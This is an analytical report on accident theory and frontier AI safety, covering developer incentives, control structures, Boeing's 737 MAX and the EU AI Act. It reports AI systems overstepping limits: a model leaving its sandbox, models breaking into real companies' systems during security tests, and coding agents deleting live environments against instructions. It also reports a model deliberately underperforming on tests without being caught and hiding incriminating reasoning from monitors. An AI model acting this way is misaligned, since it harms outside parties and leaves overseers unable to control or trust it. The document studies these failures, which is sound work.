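| Claude Mythos Preview | Earlier Claude models | Better on essentially all safety measures | *Automated Behavioral Audit* |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Slightly more invented facts, though more accurate overall | Anthropic |

The developers ran all these comparisons themselves and used different tests, so the rows do not form a single trend, though they do rule out a steady decline. Astra's improvement is large, but some of it may only reverse an earlier deterioration, since GPT-5.6 tended to overstep more than GPT-5.5.

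Progress is clearer on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker. In its tests, the share of these attacks resisted rose from 96.23 percent for Sol to 99.79 percent for Astra, which cut the success rate by a factor of about 18. The company also tests new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that it found in earlier rounds. Developers seem to make the most reliable progress on faults they can produce on demand. Less predictable misbehaviour can return when a new model is more capable or persistent.

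### Automated repair

If a developer can define a fault well enough to test for it, AI agents may be able to do much of the repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study run through an Anthropic fellowship programme, covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and invented facts. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. The agents could see one another's results but could not train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

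Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. If a model was honest 60 percent of the time before training and 90 percent after it, the method closed 75 percent of the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark score unimproved got zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

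The agents found improvements for all ten failures. In each case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the failures in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a developer needs several good tests for a failure before it can rely on this kind of repair.

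The comparison with human researchers is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best automated method closed 85 percent of the gap, while the best human idea closed 20 percent.

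But each person had at most eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, which biases it upwards because some attempts score well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might do better. So the study does not show that AI agents are better safety researchers than people with the same chance to experiment.

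It also provides little evidence about production models. In one early test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65 percent. The released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. The agent had chosen its method using the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so this was a weaker test than the hidden benchmarks. The paper's title is narrower than that of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and fits the evidence better.

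The study's most relevant result for Perrow's question may be the price of running its agents. Each costs about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus computing time for the training. At that price, a developer does not have to choose between fixing a known fault and meeting its launch date. Production pressure could still keep the developer from looking for unknown faults.

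### Rare failures

Success at correcting frequent small faults may be weak evidence that developers can correct rare large ones. OpenAI's replays cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of appearing in a million replays. Chen and colleagues also concede that their agents cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark.

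A model can also behave better and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If misbehaviour became half as common but each case did three times the harm, the expected harm would rise by half. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argues that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety while capabilities improve faster than alignment.

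Fewer observed faults can also mean that a model is hiding them better. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless calls fewer attempts and better hiding "exactly the scary combination". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in automated safety research. The results could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, so a developer would wrongly believe it had made the next model safe.

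Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that large failures often have small precursors, as the *Challenger* disaster did. OpenAI's model left its sandbox and merely published a harmless result, but the company responded with monitoring that could also catch more serious cases. This reply has some merit, but NASA explained away the precursors to *Challenger*, and the reply does not cover failures that give no warning.

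Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a system that took commands too literally would fail early and lose its users' trust. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address with better detection, partly by using AI. Astra's results make it less certain that developers can do this, but do not show that they can't.

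Their main answer is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which does not require developers to catch every failure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, uses computer worms as a precedent. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and people defended against them with safer software, faster patching and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, without having to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that many hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have done little about it.

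They also count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. That weakens the case for classifying AI development as error-avoiding in Perrow's sense. A hospital that protects its network will suffer less when a model fails, but the developer has no more reason to prevent the next failure.

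## The case that complexity and control matter more than incentives

Neither argument about incentives shows how many accidents a developer could avoid if it had every reason to try. Perrow's theory of normal accidents implies that some would still happen wherever a technology is complex and tightly coupled. Researchers have applied the theory to AI since at least 2018, and most of them write more about the technology's structure than about the companies that sell it. System safety engineers also study structure, but they think better design can prevent many accidents that Perrow considered inevitable. They treat accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints, which apply at every level from component to regulator.

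### Normal accidents in AI

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) suggests that many uses of AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Operators cannot see how a neural network reaches its output, so after an error they may not know whether a sensor, the training data or an attacker caused it. Systems that trade shares or defend computer networks also act too fast for a person to stop them. Safeguards can make matters worse, because a monitor is one more part that can fail, and people who trust it may take more risks. Maas cites the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war as a case where operators trusted an automated system without question and approved its mistakes out of habit.

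Maas expected competition to aggravate a danger the technology already posed, for example by discouraging rivals from sharing details of their failures. He thought the risk would be smaller where people had time to check a decision, as in criminal sentencing, or where everyone involved wanted safety, as in healthcare. He also feared that opaque systems would give few warnings, since nobody would know what a near miss looked like. This fear now seems too pessimistic, since OpenAI recognised the warning when its long-running model escaped its sandbox in 2026, and withdrew the model.

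Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, agreed that AI was complex but did not yet consider it tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. They still expected a normal accident eventually. They added availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two properties. Far more people can run a model than build a reactor, and models work only up to a certain accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar data. They recommended keeping coupling low where possible. For example, if a car maker connected a language model to the brakes and steering, the driver should have to confirm each operation on a screen.

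Bianchi and colleagues did not expect fatal risks any time soon. That was doubtful even then, because their essay mentions a person in India who starved after an automated system denied them food rations. They also described AI systems as specialised and unable to take on, on their own, tasks they were not designed for. Later systems no longer fit that description. Developers now sell general-purpose agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and nobody designed OpenAI's model to look for a way out of its sandbox. Models also write training data for other models and monitor them, so much of the coupling that Bianchi and colleagues expected now exists.

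### Reliable organisations and predictable failures

Dietterich was more hopeful in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) because he started from high reliability theory. Reliable organisations study their near misses and take a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for any odd event, practise improvising, and let anyone halt operations. Dietterich concluded that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot work this way.

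His example was face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 wanted people, but 2,451 of the system's alarms, or 91.3 percent, were false. Dietterich thought a police force could still use such a system reliably if staff checked every alarm. An officer with a face-recognition body camera, confronting someone who might be armed, would have no time to check.

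On this view, the same model can be safe in one organisation and dangerous in another. This is a problem for frontier developers, who sell one model to many organisations and cannot easily tell which are reliable. Dietterich also wanted AI systems to monitor their human colleagues for overconfidence and halt operations when they detected it, though by 2026 developers were more worried about monitoring the AI.

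Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy drew on both theories in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which offers a way to rate an AI system before it fails. The analyst lists everything the system can affect and rates each one. Coupling and complexity determine the risk of a system accident. The likely damage and who suffers it depend on the amount of energy involved and the gap between how widely people use the technology and how well they understand it. The analyst also estimates how quickly the system acts, how well people can see what it is doing, how often they look, and how easily they can correct it.

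One of their worked examples is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which has two targets:

| Target | Coupling | Complexity | Accident risk | Likely damage | Worst case with a malicious person in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's movement | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | About $200 |
| Cleanliness of the floor | Low | Low | Low | Low | $0 |

The robot moves within seconds of a decision and its owner rarely watches, so nobody may notice that it has sucked up something valuable. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore suggest a warning to check the bag when small things go missing. Later, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to help. Williams and Yampolskiy then added a footnote conceding that the harm was greater than they had thought possible.

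If two safety researchers can miss a hazard of a vacuum cleaner, listing the targets of a general-purpose model will be much harder. Another problem is that the damage scale relies on physical energy and counts computers as low-energy systems. A software agent can therefore score no higher than medium unless the analyst thinks to include something it might reach, such as a power station.

Their description of AI is also out of date. In 2021 they knew of no AI system that could establish itself on other people's computers. They recommended an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, for any system that might become able to break through most security. Five years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and developers sell agents that are useful largely because they are online.

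### Safety as a problem of control

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) rejected both older theories. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of the system safety approach.

They object that high reliability theory's model organisations had an easy task. Air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. High reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing." NASA never knew that much about the space shuttle, which flew with over 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among its roughly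 4,000 most critical components. AI developers don't know that much about their models either, which weakens Dietterich's hope that they could copy aircraft carriers.

Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling cause accidents, but call Perrow too pessimistic about preventing them. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, or adding backups. He was right that backups add complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed for extra safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. They can limit harm without foreseeing its cause, as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Perrow described how air traffic control became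 simpler and more loosely coupled.

A more basic objection is that both theories confuse safety with reliability. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, was lost although its parts worked as specified. Its legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. More reliable legs or software would not have helped, because the fault lay in how they interacted.

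Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. A safety control structure consists of the people, organisations and machines that keep a system within its safety constraints. Each controller acts on the level below and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its next action using a process model, which is its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. If the feedback stops, the picture becomes outdated, and even a competent and well-meaning controller can make a disastrous choice.

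This happened at Walkerton in Canada, where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. Ontario had closed a government laboratory that tested water. The private companies that replaced it had no duty to report bacteria to the relevant ministries. The health minister received no reports of a problem and so believed the water was better than it was.

### Hazard analysis for AI

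System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such gaps before an accident. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, or system states that could lead to those losses, and then draws the control structure. For each control action, the analyst considers what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short, and works out what could cause each dangerous case. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies this checklist to products built on machine learning and finds language models useful for working through it.

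AI complicates the diagram because a model can be both a controller and something that others control. For example, an engineer controls a coding agent, which controls the software it edits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts think through both roles. It leaves multi-agent and self-improving systems to later work, although developers were using groups of agents within a year.

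*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, and that frontier developers did not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a typical developer whose engineers use a coding agent, reconstructing the company's safeguards from public documents. It cites Rismani and colleagues (2024) as an earlier application of STPA. It also used a related method that looks for gaps in a published plan of control, and another that examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident.

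Their analysis stops at the boundary of the company. The table simplifies what they found and adds a regulator at the top:

| Controller | What it controls | Means of control | Feedback | Missing or weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Developer | Laws, orders, penalties | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | No public record of who at the developer prepares the summaries and reports; little data on whether safeguards still work |
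| Developer's leaders | Safety team, engineers, use of the model | Permissions, review rules, decisions on how widely to use the model | Risk assessments | Nobody named to keep the policies up to date or to restrict a model's use |
| Safety team | Agent | Monitoring, command to stop the agent | Alerts and risk scores | Alerts may come after the agent has finished |
| Engineer | Agent | Instructions, approval of code | Code and the agent's explanation of it | The reviewer relies on an explanation that the agent wrote |
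| Running agent | Company's code and infrastructure | Edits and commands | Test results, existing code | Earlier agents wrote a growing share of the tests and code |

These gaps could combine when a company gives its staff a new model, even if everyone follows the procedure. The alert thresholds are still set for the old model. An agent running the new one makes a harmful change and attaches a plausible explanation, and a careful engineer reads it and approves the code. The monitor raises an alert after the change has gone live, and the alert then has to reach somebody with the authority to stop the agent.

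This case is hypothetical, and Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any developer has these weaknesses. A company may have someone in charge of each task without saying so publicly. Other analysts might also draw the structure differently. At least one gap has narrowed, because the monitor OpenAI added for its long-running model can pause a session in progress. But the lack of a named person with the power to restrict a model's use fits the Future of Life Institute's findings on who can halt a deployment.

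### Structure without incentives, and the reverse

Some of these failures would happen even with perfect incentives. A reviewer with unlimited time would still form expectations from the agent's explanation. The Mars Polar Lander's engineers had no incentive to let it crash, and Williams and Yampolskiy had no incentive to underestimate the risk from a vacuum cleaner.

How much this matters depends on how common such failures are. Perrow thought normal accidents were a small minority of accidents, even at nuclear plants. Carlucci and colleagues decline to estimate how likely or severe the hazards they list are, because the necessary data isn't public. Their list therefore cannot show what share of AI accidents would remain if every developer put safety first.

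Incentives also help cause some of the structural problems. Carlucci and colleagues expect a developer's safeguards to loosen together over months because of productivity, alert fatigue and trust. They expect exceptions to the rules to accumulate, staff to remove alerts that never find anything, and the same number of reviewers to have to read more and more code. Alert fatigue could wear down any team, however well motivated. But the demand for productivity is a form of production pressure, and a company could hire more reviewers or limit its agents' output if it were willing to pay.

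The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 suggests that good engineering is hard to sustain under bad incentives. Dulac and colleagues describe a loop in which outside pressure led NASA to launch more often, and each success raised expectations. Safety work delayed launches, so NASA gave it lower priority. Accidents usually take time to follow cuts to safety work, so the cuts looked harmless, which encouraged more. Before the accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a space station deadline. One remedy Dulac and colleagues suggest is for outsiders to enforce safety standards, so that schedule and budget pressures cannot weaken them. They argue for better engineering, but this remedy works by changing the pressures on the engineers.

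Some designs withstand pressure better than others. Dulac and colleagues mention plugs and sockets shaped to prevent wiring errors, which work just as well when a deadline is close. But a rule that every change must be reviewed depends on the reviewer having time. Most of the safeguards in the control structure above are procedures or software settings, which a developer can relax much more easily than an aircraft maker can rebuild a cockpit.

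An agent that deliberately evades its monitors is harder to fit into either explanation. In their account of drift, Carlucci and colleagues assume that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and they say a scheming agent would violate this assumption. Better incentives would give a developer more reason to look for evasion, and a better control structure would give it more chances to notice, but the developer might still fail to recognise evasion in a model that hid it well.

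### AI on Perrow's chart

Authors disagree about where AI belongs on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling, largely because they are placing different things on it. Maas placed networked systems in finance and war, which he considered complex and tightly coupled. Bianchi and colleagues put the models of 2023 on the looser side and future models on the tighter side. Williams and Yampolskiy rated each target separately, so a vacuum cleaner has two positions. Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, and a frontier developer is partly a research firm.

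Giving the whole industry a single position would hide the differences within it. A chatbot that advises one person is complex inside but loosely coupled to the world, since the user can check the answer or ignore it. An agent that can change a company's code without waiting for approval belongs in the complex and tightly coupled cell, nearer to nuclear plants. So does a model that thousands of applications depend on, because one faulty update can reach them all at once. Training a model is also complex, but a developer can usually pause it and investigate.

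Developers have more control over coupling than over complexity. Nobody can yet make a frontier model whose workings are fully understood, but a company can require approval before an agent acts, or delay a launch until its monitors are ready. Both steps take time, and a company racing a rival has a reason to remove that slack, as the captain of the *Torrey Canyon* did.

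## Who is the manufacturer and who is the operator

The captain of the *Torrey Canyon* steered a ship that other people had designed, owned and inspected. Aviation also divides these roles, but a single frontier AI company can hold several of them at once. Whether frontier AI development is error-inducing or error-avoiding therefore depends on whose conduct we judge.

| Role | Shipping | Aviation | Frontier AI |
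|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the system | Shipbuilder | Aircraft maker | Developer |
| Keeps it running | Owner | Airline | Developer or cloud host |
| Decides what to use it for | Owner or charterer | Airline | Deployer, or the developer itself |
| Controls it from moment to moment | Master | Flight crew | User, or the model when it works as an agent |
| Checks that it is safe | Classification society | Regulator, often relying on the maker's staff | Developer, sometimes with an outside evaluator |

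Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. Shipowners pay for the inspections and can switch societies. AI evaluators are in a similar position. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients, according to ComplexDiscovery. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* presents its test results as part of a "new collaboration" with Meta. But a developer can usually release a model without outside approval, while a ship without a class certificate is hard to insure.

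OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT, runs the product, and decided that both were safe enough to release. Having one company do all three makes faults quicker to correct, but no second organisation has both the expertise and the interest to object.

The manufacturer and the operator can be different parties when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads the weights can host and alter the model. Outside researchers can inspect it more closely, but the developer may not know who its operators are. The US government told developers that its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover models with released weights, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*.

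When a developer uses a model only inside the company, the developer holds every role in the table except perhaps hosting. The users are its employees, so no customer can complain or leave. The model can still harm outsiders if it reaches their systems. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased systems with reduced safeguards.

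### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation separates the maker, the operator and the regulator, but Boeing's 737 MAX shows that the separation can fail. When Airbus announced the more efficient A320neo airliner, Boeing could design a new aircraft or put larger engines on the 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, according to Barkett and colleagues. Airlines would also avoid costly simulator training if regulators accepted the result as a variant of the existing 737. But the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the aircraft pitched up too steeply.

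Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in rare conditions. It later gave the software more power and made it rely on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. The company judged each change acceptable. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would counter a malfunction within about four seconds. According to the 2020 report of the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

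Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis and certification on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Delegating this work makes sense, because the people who design an aircraft know it best. But FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about the process. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how powerful the system had become.

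In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew find the switches that disabled MCAS, and they landed safely. Their fault report left out part of what had happened. The airline flew the aircraft again the next morning with a different crew, who did not find the solution, and all 189 people on board died.

In its statement on the preliminary investigation, Boeing stressed that the earlier crew had used an existing procedure. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its crew had used the switches, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched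 the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A month later, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, still said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the procedures.

Pilots and mechanics made mistakes, and Indonesian investigators listed some of these among the contributing factors. But Boeing had relied on pilots as the backup for a failure it had not told them about. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had clear information on the fault, and they responded mainly by reminding pilots of a procedure.

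Aviation's protections had weakened, but the accident record did not show it because US passenger airlines had not had a fatal crash since 2009. Some protections still worked after the second accident. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the American fleet stayed on the ground for 20 months while Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. It took 346 deaths and action by other countries' regulators to get the fleet grounded and MCAS changed. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 and a regulator with the legal power to refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas frontier developers have neither and judge their own models.

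### The moral crumple zone

Boeing's pilots were in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the pilots in charge.

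Another of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the people in the control room took much of the blame. Wallace and Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* notes that the equipment vendor and the company operating the plant also blamed each other. It describes a similar dispute at Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, where a Texaco drilling rig broke into a salt mine under the lake and the whole lake drained into the mine within seven hours. Texaco and the mine's owner accused each other instead of examining the lake, the rig and the mine as one system.

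The engineer who approves an AI agent's code is an obvious person to blame in this way. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours the previous December by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying the engineer had broader permissions than expected. That may be accurate, but the engineer's permissions do not explain why the agent attempted such a drastic repair. Amazon had made the agent, deployed it and employed the engineer, so distinguishing user error from tool error divided responsibility within a single company.

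### The tests at Irregular

Irregular, another company, was the party closest to the failures in its tests. It was testing whether models could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized business. Its engineers made up a name for the business that matched a real internet domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to "human oversight" and says internet access was also available by mistake.

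The models' instructions gave the addresses of the simulated business inside Irregular's network, and the vast majority of runs stayed there. A model acted against real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incidents happened in May and that Irregular told the developers in late July. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar cases with Irregular.

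Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model had broken into another company. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) had identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, citing an unnamed source, that it changed the other company's internal systems. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before and that the model had neither escaped a sandbox nor done anything sophisticated.

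Google confirmed its own cases on 18 September. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's system. In two others, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google says Gemini stopped once it determined the companies were real, that it did no damage, and that the breaches were not misalignment. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought it needed to disclose the breaches publicly.

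Accounts differ on who operated the models. ComplexDiscovery describes Irregular as the operator of the test environment, while SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) says that Meta and Irregular ran the model together. Irregular controlled the network, but the developers had trained the models and commissioned the tests. OpenAI attributed its case partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, and Irregular now wants a clearer process for agreeing on test setups with its customers. This looks more like shared operation than a mistake by one contractor.

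Irregular is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, since it could have disconnected the network, but blaming it alone would leave out the makers. If the reports are accurate, Muse Spark altered a real company's systems, whereas Gemini stopped when it recognised its mistake. The operator made the same error in both cases, so the models' behaviour may explain part of the difference. This is weak evidence, because very few runs went wrong and outsiders have not seen the records. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, acknowledged a role for the maker, saying in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that the events show the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly.

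Constantin treats the episode as a failure of supplier management more than of model control. The developers still share in that failure, since they chose the supplier. Irregular says it typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete such evaluations, and haste may have made its checks less thorough. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls misconfigurations by testing partners unacceptable. It asks who at Meta may approve running a model with reduced safeguards and whether Meta's staff watched the tests in real time.

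Irregular also said that the victim's real domain lacked several common security practices. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's explanations of the name clash. Irregular described a lapse by its staff, said the domain was not widely known, and warned that new domains can appear after a test is designed. Woodward thought only one of these could be the actual cause. He may be too strict, since staff could have missed an obscure domain through carelessness. But Irregular did not say how many incidents there were and gave few dates, so outsiders cannot divide the responsibility with much confidence.

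The US agencies' October practices define a control incident by the limits that "the operator" imposes on an agent. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agent must have taken significant actions that nobody told it to take. The Irregular cases would probably qualify, whether or not Google calls them misalignment. The agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations, so the agencies would not accept human error as a complete excuse. But the definition works best with one operator, because when a developer and an evaluator share control, each can assume the other is responsible for the boundary.

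### Providers and deployers in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) assigns these duties in advance to providers and deployers, and a company can be both. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes.

Most duties fall on providers. For a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider has to manage risks, write technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and monitor it once it is in use. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. These high-risk duties do not apply yet, but separate duties for providers of general-purpose models already do. These providers have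 to tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce large-scale risks.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A company that adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to help by supplying information, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid some responsibility through its terms of use, even if it expects customers to ignore them.

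Different rules apply to a company that retrains the underlying model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, it generally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Few deployers come near that threshold, but modifications far below it can still be dangerous. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, broke its safeguards.

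The Act also covers less of what a developer does before releasing a model. It largely excludes research and testing before release, although it regulates planned tests in real-world conditions. Its preamble exempts a developer's own model from the duties for general-purpose models if the company uses it only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption may cover some experiments with unreleased models, but arguably not a model that writes the code for a product the developer sells.

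### Careful makers and careless deployers

Accident rates differ greatly between airlines that fly the same kinds of aircraft, which suggests that manufacturers and operators can differ, with one error-avoiding and the other error-inducing. The equivalent claim for AI would be that developers find and correct faults while their customers use models carelessly.

Several failures fit this claim. In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, which it had prepared with the help of an OpenAI model and which contained invented references. It was widely known in the industry by then that language models invent references, and the firm could have checked the ones in its report. The same year, security researchers found that the password "123456" opened an administrator account for the hiring chatbot McDonald's used, exposing records of up to 64 million job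 applications. A better model would not have prevented this. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit had not taken the ordinary precaution of keeping test and live databases separate.

Irregular was another operator that failed in 2026, although it was an evaluator and not a commercial deployer. Models also exceeded the scope of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that summer. The institute's monitoring detected this three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). Irregular's customers, by contrast, learned of their cases about two months afterwards. The institute's response shows that operators can do better with today's models.

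These examples do not clear the developers of responsibility. Deloitte did not teach the model to invent references, and Replit's customer had given the agent a clear instruction. Developers often tell users to check a model's answers, but many customers buy the product to save the time that checking takes. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. A developer that knows how people use its model shares responsibility for their inattention.

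The developers are also among the largest deployers, through their own chatbots and coding agents, so many of the same executives and commercial pressures shape both development and deployment. The list of failures includes only those that reached the press. It gives no failure rate, because uneventful deployments rarely make news, and it doesn't show which deployers learned from a mistake, as Replit did when it separated its databases after the deletion.

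Different verdicts for the manufacturer and the operator are most plausible where a separate company builds a product on a developer's model and controls what the model can access. Even then, the developer would have to learn of its customers' failures to count as careful. An academic who read Deloitte's report discovered the invented references, and the public learned of them through the press.

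## Whether harm done by AI systems gets back to the developers

The academic who spotted Deloitte's invented references helped OpenAI in a way that developers cannot count on. Before a developer can learn from a harm, somebody has to notice it, trace it to an AI system, work out whose model was involved and report it. Then someone at the developer has to act. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the route into public incident databases as a funnel that loses cases at each stage.

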